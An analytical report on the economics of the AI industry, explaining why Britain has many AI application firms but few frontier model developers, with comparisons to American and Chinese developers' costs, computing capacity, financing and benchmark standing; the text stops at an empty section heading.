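# Why Britain has strong AI application firms but few frontier model developers

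## The AI supply chain and how Britain's place in it is measured

The United Kingdom's artificial intelligence (AI) industry consists mainly of companies that sell AI products for particular uses. Darktrace, for example, sells software that detects intruders on computer networks, and Tractable sells software that assesses damage from road accidents. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the number of AI companies of all kinds at 5,862. But hardly any British-owned company trains general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, at the level of the leading American and Chinese laboratories. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the AI minister was warned in October 2026 that Britain risked becoming a "high value AI customer" unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms.

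The usual explanations for the gap are computing power, capital, talent, foreign ownership, electricity prices and copyright law. Testing them requires defining some terms, because "AI company" covers very different businesses and "British" has more than one meaning.

### From chips to products

The AI supply chain runs in layers from chips and data centres, through general-purpose models, to finished products. Firms in each layer sell to firms in the next.

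The first layer of the AI supply chain is chips. Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which specialised chips perform far faster than ordinary processors. The total number of operations, in FLOP, is the model's training compute. Usually one company designs such a chip and another makes it. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own designs, and Huawei of China has a small but growing share. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and its American expansion began operating in 2025. Britain's place in this layer is in design. Arm, in Cambridge, licenses processor designs to other companies. The Council for Science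 and Technology, which advises the prime minister, sees an opportunity for Britain to build a globally competitive industry in AI chip design, which implies that the country does not have one yet.

The main buyers of AI chips are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which install the chips in data centres and rent out time on them. The standard unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI estimates that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and that this total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose capacity stayed the same for two years would see its share fall to roughly an eleventh of what it was. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, so Britain can have no more than about 540. The number of data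 centres is only a crude measure of capacity, since it counts a small server hall the same as a campus that uses as much power as a city.

In the third layer, developers train foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted by other people to many tasks. A developer needs computing capacity both to train the model and for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. Some developers sell access, typically through a programming interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Developers released 45 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's 2025 data this way. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. American companies lead this layer, followed by Chinese companies.

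Application firms, at the top of the supply chain, sell AI products for particular uses, running on either their own specialised models or other companies' models. The cost of entry is much lower here because a start-up can rent a model by the request and own no chips, but this makes it dependent on its suppliers. In interviews for the UK government's sector study, some British firms, particularly those with advanced or sensitive applications, worried about their reliance on foreign cloud services and language models.

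Companies often work in more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications to the public, so a British start-up's supplier may also be its competitor.

### Frontier developers and application firms

A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself. This definition is relative, whereas the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence* defines frontier systems absolutely, as large foundation models that approach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. More developers meet an absolute standard every year, as followers catch up with what the leaders could do earlier. The relative definition suits this report's question better because the complaint about Britain concerns the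 best models currently on sale.

The line between application firms and frontier developers is clear at the extremes. A firm that sends its customers' questions to an American model and presents the answers in a good interface is an application firm. OpenAI is a frontier developer, although it also sells applications. In between, some firms fine-tune open-weight models on their own data, and others train specialised models from scratch for speech, video or driving. Such firms have researchers, training budgets and rented chips, and from the inside they may look much like small frontier laboratories.

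Frontier developers differ from application firms in the generality of their models. Even the best driving model in the world is no help with a contract or a proof, so its maker counts here as an application firm, however advanced its science.

The distinction matters because training of some sort is common in Britain. The UK government's sector study used language models to tag each firm, based on its website, with the technologies it develops or applies. Thirty-six per cent of firms got the tag "model training" and 25% got "sub-frontier models", compared with 2% for "foundation model training" and 1% for "frontier models". That 1% is about 59 of the 5,862 companies, too many for all of them to be frontier developers. A firm can get the tag by applying frontier models, and the study also covers the British operations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

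### Location, ownership and control

In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the technology secretary wrote that Britain was "home to" pioneering firms "like Google DeepMind, ARM, and Wayve". All three have their headquarters in England, but Google owns DeepMind, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought ARM in 2016. Wayve, a start-up that develops self-driving software, was the only one of the three that no larger company had bought.

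A laboratory can be British by location because its researchers work in Britain, pay tax there, train students and sometimes leave to found companies nearby. American developers are increasingly British in this sense too. Anthropic registered a British business in January 2023, and both Anthropic and OpenAI more than doubled their British headcount between 2023 and 2024. Of all the AI companies in the sector study, about 9% had headquarters abroad in 2023, rising to 16% in 2024.

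A company's owners appoint its management, collect its profits and can sell it. A company can be partly British-owned. Foreign funds can hold much of the equity in a start-up with British founders, especially once it needs growth capital, meaning large investments to expand a company that already has a product. In 2026 DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that half of the venture capital in British AI came from the United States and that about 57% of the proceeds from exits, when investors sell their stakes, went back there.

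Control concerns who can use the technology and who can stop them. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, describes how foreign control can reach British operations through data centres, models or applications. An entirely British-owned company with all its employees in London can therefore lose its product if a foreign supplier or government cuts off the model it relies on. The US administration's restriction of Anthropic's latest models in 2026 made this a practical concern, and the House of Commons science committee cited it as a sign of Britain's precarious position, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

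Control does not simply follow from the other two. Suppose a British hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Nobody in that model's history was British, yet no one abroad can switch the hospital's copy off. A closed model from Google DeepMind may owe a lot to people in London, and the hospital could use it only for as long as Google and the American government allowed. (The hospital would still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version, and on Nvidia for the next server.)

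"Sovereign AI" means AI capability that a country can run and direct without another state's permission. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reported that the Council, in official advice sent to the AI minister in July 2026, defined AI sovereignty in terms of having enough influence. A country could meet this softer standard without a frontier developer of its own, provided it held something that others needed. Deals for access do not obviously qualify. ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) objected that Britain's partnerships with the big technology companies were access agreements and did little to build domestic capability.

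### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI's AI Index provides the figure that most directly supports the claim of British weakness. The figure is based on a database from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff pick out "notable" models by hand for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

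Under the counting rule, a model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it is affiliated with an institution there. A model with authors in several countries counts once for each country. A separate tally by organisation puts OpenAI first with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. This tally counts all of DeepMind's work under Google.

The country rule seems to make it easy for a model to count as British, since one author in London is enough. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its work feeds into Google's most powerful models, as the Economics Observatory notes. Google had 12 notable models in 2025, so a British total of one looks too low. A likely reason is that many commercial models are now released without a paper that lists authors by office. Whoever fills in the database then has little more than the company's name to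 go on, and Google is based in California. If so, the count is closer to a measure of ownership than its rule suggests, and work done in London has been counted as American.

The same database gives a different picture over longer periods. The Economics Observatory found British involvement in more than 100 models, the earliest from the University of Edinburgh in 1968. Between 2014 and 2025 the University of Oxford produced 17 notable models, more than Anthropic's 13. This does not make Oxford the stronger frontier developer, because the count gives every notable model the same weight. A model can be notable because other researchers cite it or because it set a record on one narrow task, and it then counts as much as a general-purpose system that was very expensive to train.

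Small totals are also sensitive to revision. Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years, and the 2025 figures are a snapshot from 12 February 2026. One late addition would double Britain's total. South Korea ranks third largely because of one company, LG AI Research, which had four notable models, so the gap between South Korea and Britain is about the output of one laboratory. The gap with the United States and China is much larger, and no plausible correction would close it. Even if Britain got credit for all 12 of Google's models, it would have fewer than half as many as China.

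### Counting companies and revenue

The most detailed count of AI companies in Britain is the government's annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study*. The series now runs from 2022 to 2025, so the 2024 figures used here are a year older than the latest.

Britain's standard industrial classification has no code for AI, so Perspective Economics, the consultancy that carried out the 2024 study, used language models to search for AI companies on company websites, in news and in official sources. It matched the results to company accounts and investment records, and added 298 survey responses and 52 interviews. The study excludes companies that only use AI from other suppliers. The consultancy acknowledges that this boundary has become hard to draw, because a company that builds its product on another firm's model can look much like one that only uses such a model to make its product.

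They then split the companies into two groups. A "dedicated" firm makes its money mainly from its own AI product, platform, hardware or technical service, and all its revenue counts. A "diversified" firm offers AI as part of a broader business, and its revenue counts only in proportion to the estimated share of its employees who work on AI. A data company with £1 billion in revenue and 5,000 staff, 250 of them working on AI, would add £50 million to the total, regardless of how much its customers paid for the AI.

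| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| Revenue of dedicated firms (£bn) | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| AI revenue of diversified firms (£bn) | 5.4 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
| Total AI revenue (£bn) | 10.6 | 14.2 | 23.9 |

Total revenue more than doubled in two years, as the last row shows. But dedicated firms, whose main business is AI, earned less in 2024 than in 2022, so all of the net increase came from diversified firms.

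Some of that increase comes from relabelling. The consultants accept that firms now describe as AI what they used to call software or data analytics, and 165 large firms, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group, came into scope in 2024 partly because of how they describe their products. But relabelling by newcomers cannot explain all of the increase, because the 2,116 companies in the data since 2022 raised their AI revenue from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion. The remaining £8.5 billion of the 2024 total came from companies that were not in the data in 2022. Some of the growth among the 2,116 companies may also reflect relabelling, since the estimate of how many people work on AI also draws on information from the web.

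The 320 large companies bring in 85% of the revenue, and the 4,114 with fewer than ten employees bring in 2%. Among dedicated firms, 24 large ones earn about half of the £4.9 billion, while 2,714 micro-businesses earn £339 million, an average of about £125,000 each.

Foreign-owned firms earn some of this revenue. The UK government's sector study lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta as the firms that added most to estimated revenue and employment. It also names DeepMind among the companies behind the growth in dedicated revenue, along with Wayve, the fraud-detection firm Featurespace and the American data company Databricks. DeepMind, a London laboratory, therefore adds to the figures for the British AI sector, while the AI Index counts it under Google, an American company. Each convention is reasonable for its own purpose, but the two results are not directly comparable because they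 define "British" differently.

The Office for National Statistics' *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, treats residency and economic ownership as unsolved problems in measuring AI's contribution. A model may be owned by a company in one country, designed by staff in a second and run on servers in a third, and national accounts have to decide where to record its value.

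### Strong in applications, weak at the frontier?

The second half of this claim is better supported than the first. The notable-model count and the 1% of firms with a frontier tag are both consistent with there being almost no British-owned frontier developers. But if "British" means located in Britain, the claim is wrong or at least badly incomplete, because it leaves out DeepMind.

Whether Britain is strong in AI applications depends on the measure. Britain has many AI companies and founds more every year. Tech Nation, a body that supports technology start-ups, counted more than $11 billion of venture capital for British AI companies in the first half of 2026, a record for any half-year, even though it published the figure three weeks before the period ended (IT Brief UK, *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds*, 2026). There are also signs that AI does well where Britain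 already had a strong industry. In *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026) studied British AI firms from 2000 to 2024 and found that those in general financial services had the highest average revenue, £33.9 million. The average covers only 33 firms, so a few big ones could account for it.

This evidence supports the claim that Britain produces many AI application firms and attracts money to them, and that many of these firms depend on models and cloud services from abroad. It does not show that Britain is strong relative to other countries. The sector study counts 5,862 British companies using a British definition, and without a French or South Korean count on the same terms, that total could be high or could merely reflect a thorough search. Dedicated firms earn about £1.5 million each on average, which suggests that the sector consists more of young companies than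 of established, successful ones.

The companies seem largely resigned to that dependence. Those that raised it in interviews for the sector study also doubted that Britain could build fully sovereign AI, because the costs were too high and the capital was not available.

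## The United States: why frontier development gathers in a few firms

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are young companies that rent most of their computing power. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and had a very profitable advertising business long before it sold a language model. But all three spend enormous sums on research and training before the first sale and comparatively little on each request after that, and industries with such costs tend to have few firms.

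### Fixed costs and the break-even point

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the resulting model. Call this fixed cost F. Inference costs grow with use, because every request takes up chip time and electricity. If a unit of use sells for a price p and costs c to serve, each sale leaves p − c towards the fixed cost. The developer breaks even once it has sold this many units:

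F / (p − c)

Its break-even revenue is F divided by the gross margin, the fraction of each dollar of sales left after the cost of serving the customer.

For example, a developer might have fixed costs of $5 billion a year, charge $10 per unit and spend $5 to serve each one. Its margin would be 50%, and it would have to sell a billion units, for revenue of $10 billion, to break even. If a rival forced the price down 20% to $8, each unit would contribute $3 instead of $5, and the developer would have to sell two-thirds more units, or 1.67 billion, for revenue of $13.3 billion.

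Britain's dedicated AI firms had combined revenue of £4.9 billion in 2024, or about $6.3 billion. At a 50% margin, that would leave $3.1 billion, which could not pay for this hypothetical developer even if the firms spent none of it on their own products. A British developer could earn more by selling abroad, as the Americans do, but to cover its costs it would have to sell more than the country's entire dedicated AI industry does now.

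The $5 billion assumption is reasonable. Using figures from late in the year, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Inference spending left a margin of 40%, so Anthropic needed about $10 billion of revenue to pay for training alone, more than twice what it had.

OpenAI's costs were larger still. It spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025 and earned $13.1 billion in revenue, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI财务数据*, a Chinese news report on the company's audited accounts. OpenAI would therefore have lost money even if serving its users had cost nothing. Its total spending was about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, based on the $34 billion reported by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

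A developer that sells enough can get past this point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, so the underlying business was still profitable. (Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of it came from revaluing convertible notes as the company became more valuable, which says little about the economics of AI.)

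### Why the fixed cost keeps rising

If F stayed the same, a growing market would make room for more developers. A standard model of competition makes this precise. Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product, and N identical firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Each firm then earns S/N² before it pays its fixed cost. New firms enter until S/N² has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

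A market of $100 billion with a fixed cost of $4 billion has room for five firms. If the market grows to $400 billion, it has room for ten.

The economist John Sutton studied what happens when firms choose F themselves. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms competed through advertising, large markets did not break up into many small firms, because a larger market gave each firm a reason to advertise more. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, endogenous because it results from competition and sunk because a firm that leaves the industry cannot recover it. In the example, if rivals push the fixed cost up to $16 billion while the market grows to $400 billion, the market still has room for only five firms.

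The argument applies to AI if more spending produces a noticeably better model and customers switch to get it. Customers do seem to switch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) linked Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period of weaker model quality, when users disliked several of its releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. This is one commentator's interpretation, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. Still, a company whose customers react this quickly can hardly save money by skipping a generation of models.

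The cost of training has risen accordingly. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The estimate includes only the share of the chips' working life that each run uses. A developer that wants its own chips needs far more money at the outset, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year.

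A training run is also only part of F. A laboratory must pay for experiments, failed runs and researchers too, which is how OpenAI could spend $19.2 billion on research and development in a year when a single run still cost far less. Estimates of the cost of training one model therefore understate the cost of being a frontier developer, and a newcomer that budgets for only one run will not have enough money.

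Computing capacity is a broader measure because it covers experiments as well as finished models, although it also includes inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year. The estimate is based on OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the two years. The figures for its rivals are less certain.

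| Developer | Estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more |
| xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | an unknown part of Meta's 2.3 million |

Spending has kept rising since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and $9.9 billion in the third, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That is a 76% increase in three months, while revenue rose by 47%. Some of the increase paid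 for serving more customers, but the published totals do not separate this from research.

A newcomer would have to match the leaders' spending this year and their higher spending next year. Even a generous one-off grant pays for only one generation of models.

### How success pays for more success

Revenue is the most direct feedback helping the leaders stay ahead. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed expansions of its computing deals with Amazon and Google, each for more than a gigawatt, and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. Epoch AI expects such growth to give OpenAI and Anthropic a larger share of the world's computing power, and suspects that demand from the two companies caused AI chip rental prices to rise by about 30% in early 2026.

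When chips are scarce, a company with good prospects also gets them more cheaply. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, and it blamed short-term purchases for most of its third-quarter loss. Sacra puts these purchases at $5 billion. To get the lower price, a developer has to commit to years of payments, and suppliers will accept that commitment only from a company they expect to survive.

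AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. In the break-even formula, a long contract lowers c, the cost of serving each customer, but the developer owes the money even if the customers leave, so much of what used to be a variable cost has become part of the fixed cost, F.

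The experience of Elon Musk's xAI suggests that frontier developers need customers as well as chips. The company built two of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Forlini reports that further deals with SpaceX brought the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

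Money and chips also attract researchers, who can test an idea at full scale only where the hardware exists. When Meta tried to catch up in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and promised their laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the country still has more of them than any other, and its laboratories kept expanding during the decline, so rising immigration cannot be what sustains them.

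The feedback from usage data is harder to demonstrate. In principle, a developer can learn from users' conversations where its model fails and, where the terms of service allow it, train on them. But having the largest audience has not guaranteed having the best model. OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, yet Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June 2026. Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from business customers, according to the investment firm InterCapital. These customers may provide more useful information than casual users do, particularly about programming, where a test can show whether the model's work was correct.

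The leaders hope that their models will soon do much of the research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Outsiders can use the same models for their own research, but they have to wait for the release and pay the leaders for access.

### Computing power in exchange for equity

OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars of computing power before they had billions in revenue, and they got much of it through deals with the largest cloud companies. In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the developer, and the developer commits to spending a larger sum on the cloud company's servers over the following years. The cloud company gains a big customer and a stake in the developer's success. If it designs chips, as Amazon and Google do, it also gains a demanding user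 for them.

According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to buy up to $25 billion of additional equity in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. If both companies carry out the deal in full, Amazon will receive at least four dollars in sales for each dollar it invests. Amazon also recorded a paper gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to its quarterly report, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

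Money also flows mostly from OpenAI to Microsoft, its main early backer. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development, and received $303 million from Microsoft, 杨 reports. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its cloud. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from those sales but has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

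One worry is that these deals are circular, because part of what a cloud company invests comes back as its own revenue. Both parties can then appear to be growing faster than outside demand would justify. The worry has become less serious for Anthropic, at least, which had revenue of $33.2 billion and compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sales of its models could therefore pay for its computing power, although some of the revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also investors.

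The investors have gained little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". After the stock market listing, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic will choose a majority of the directors.

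The hyperscalers have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers, which compete with it, could put their own need for computing power first and could learn about its plans from its orders. To reduce its dependence on them, it is leasing capacity in dedicated data centres for $125.2 billion over five years, which few companies could afford.

A British developer could make the same kind of deal, but probably not with a British partner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Founders in London might keep all the voting rights in their company and still depend on one of these firms to train their next model.

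### American capital and computing capacity

Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 83% of the world total and 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because the Chinese government also invests through state-backed funds.

The American figure also leaves a lot out. Private investment means money that investors put into companies, so a data centre that Google builds with its own profits does not count. Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and most of the hyperscalers' operating profits were going into it. By June, even Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI expansion.

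Single companies now raise as much as a whole industry once did. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in early 2026, while all British AI companies together raised about $11 billion of venture capital in the first half of that year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. A British competitor would face a rival that can lose several billion dollars a year for decades without raising more.

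Customs records of chip imports are a better guide to where AI computing power has gone than the count of 5,427 American data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports in an October 2026 update that 72% of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries, including Britain. An older estimate, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gave the United States about 75% and China 15% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in early 2025. The two studies measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure does not show that China's share fell.

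A country's share of AI computing power depends on whether it is counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. This estimate excludes smuggled chips. Companies can also use computing power they do not own. Anthropic reached the frontier while renting nearly all of its capacity, and in principle a company in Manchester can rent the same servers in Virginia as a company in San Francisco.

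This weakens one of the usual explanations for Britain's position, its shortage of domestic data centres. A company can train a frontier model without data centres in its own country if it has the money to rent capacity abroad and enough standing with cloud providers to get it when others want it too. Domestic capacity matters more for sovereignty, because a foreign government can cut off access to servers on its own territory.

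### One winner or several?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more. Fixed costs favour this outcome, because two developers that split a market must each pay the fixed cost F. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers and to stop a dominant developer from extending its power to the products built on its models.

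A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition between the leading developers but still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration. One danger they examined is tipping, in which a lead reinforces itself until a single company has most of the market. Another is vertical integration, in which a company that controls chips or cloud services favours its own models over those of its customers. Google could do this, since it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

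So far, no single firm has come to dominate the market. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue, and its operating margin, before share-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. The company attributed the fall in margin mainly to expensive short-term compute. Even so, a monopolist would have had less reason to cut prices while its costs were rising.

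Over a longer period prices have fallen much further. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index tracked the price of using models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a widely used test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers have gained enormously, but a model now loses most of its commercial value within a year or two, and its developer has to spend F again to have one that sells at a good price. Falling prices are therefore evidence against monopoly, but they do not reduce the cost of reaching the frontier.

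Followers have also stayed close to the leaders. Chinese developers have much less private investment, yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the performance ranking that Lynch cites. Efficient design can make up for some of the difference in scale. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from an American non-profit institute, gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A small model can do well on standard tests and still fail at long or unusual tasks, but this may not matter to a company that needs a model to sort insurance claims.

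Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for such work. Their developers still have to pay for training, but they give up much of the revenue that could fund it, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without them. Someone else has to cover the cost, such as a parent company with other products to sell, a government or a patient investor. Open-weight models help Britain's application firms, which can choose the cheapest adequate model, more than they help anyone in Britain who wants to train one.

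Sutton's theory fits these facts better than natural monopoly does. It predicts a few firms that compete hard and spend heavily, and it allows the leader to change. The biggest American developers also sell to somewhat different customers, which helps more than one survive. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with the rest going to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses.

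That remainder also limits how long the leaders can keep growing at their recent pace. In a simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Keeping up the fourfold pace would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. A slowdown would give latecomers only limited relief, because F would stop multiplying but stay at the level the leaders had reached, and the leaders would by then have most of the chips.

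## China: close to the frontier with far less private investment

Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, less than OpenAI alone spent on research and development. Yet in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. These figures are weak evidence against the argument from fixed costs, because Chinese companies spent much more on AI than $12.4 billion and a percentage is a poor measure of the distance between two models.

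### How far behind Chinese models are

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the scores: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference d between two players matters. The higher-rated model can expect this share of the votes:

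1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point difference implies that voters preferred the American model 56% of the time. The percentage gap is much less meaningful, because Arena could shrink it to 1.6% by adding 1,000 points to every score, without any change in the models.

China's gap with the US also narrowed on other measures in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing start-up Moonshot, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

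That conclusion looked weaker by the end of October, when the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model capability. The strongest open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version, but on the new one Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12, with 46 points to the leader's 58. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on deliberately or by accident, now make up 60% of the index, and long practical tasks have more weight than before. According to a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points by early December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best Chinese model, was twelfth with 47.

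American models do not always beat Chinese ones on private tests. One new private test measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes to their code. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimates it by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

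p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results, then checks when an American model first reached the Chinese model's capability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag was only about two months. The gap depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a set of published mathematics problems, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

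Later Chinese models did somewhat better. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was six months behind overall. Its results on cyberattacks were uneven. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 completed 17 on average and the leading American models 28.5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a lag of only 93 days, based on a separate Artificial Analysis measure of progress.

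The best-supported estimate is that Chinese models were about six months behind the frontier in the middle of 2026. The lag may have grown since, although part of the 18-point gap in December exists because Fable 5.2 is newer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also matters less for some purposes than for others. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranks far down the new index, but in one experiment it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

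### What the investment figure leaves out

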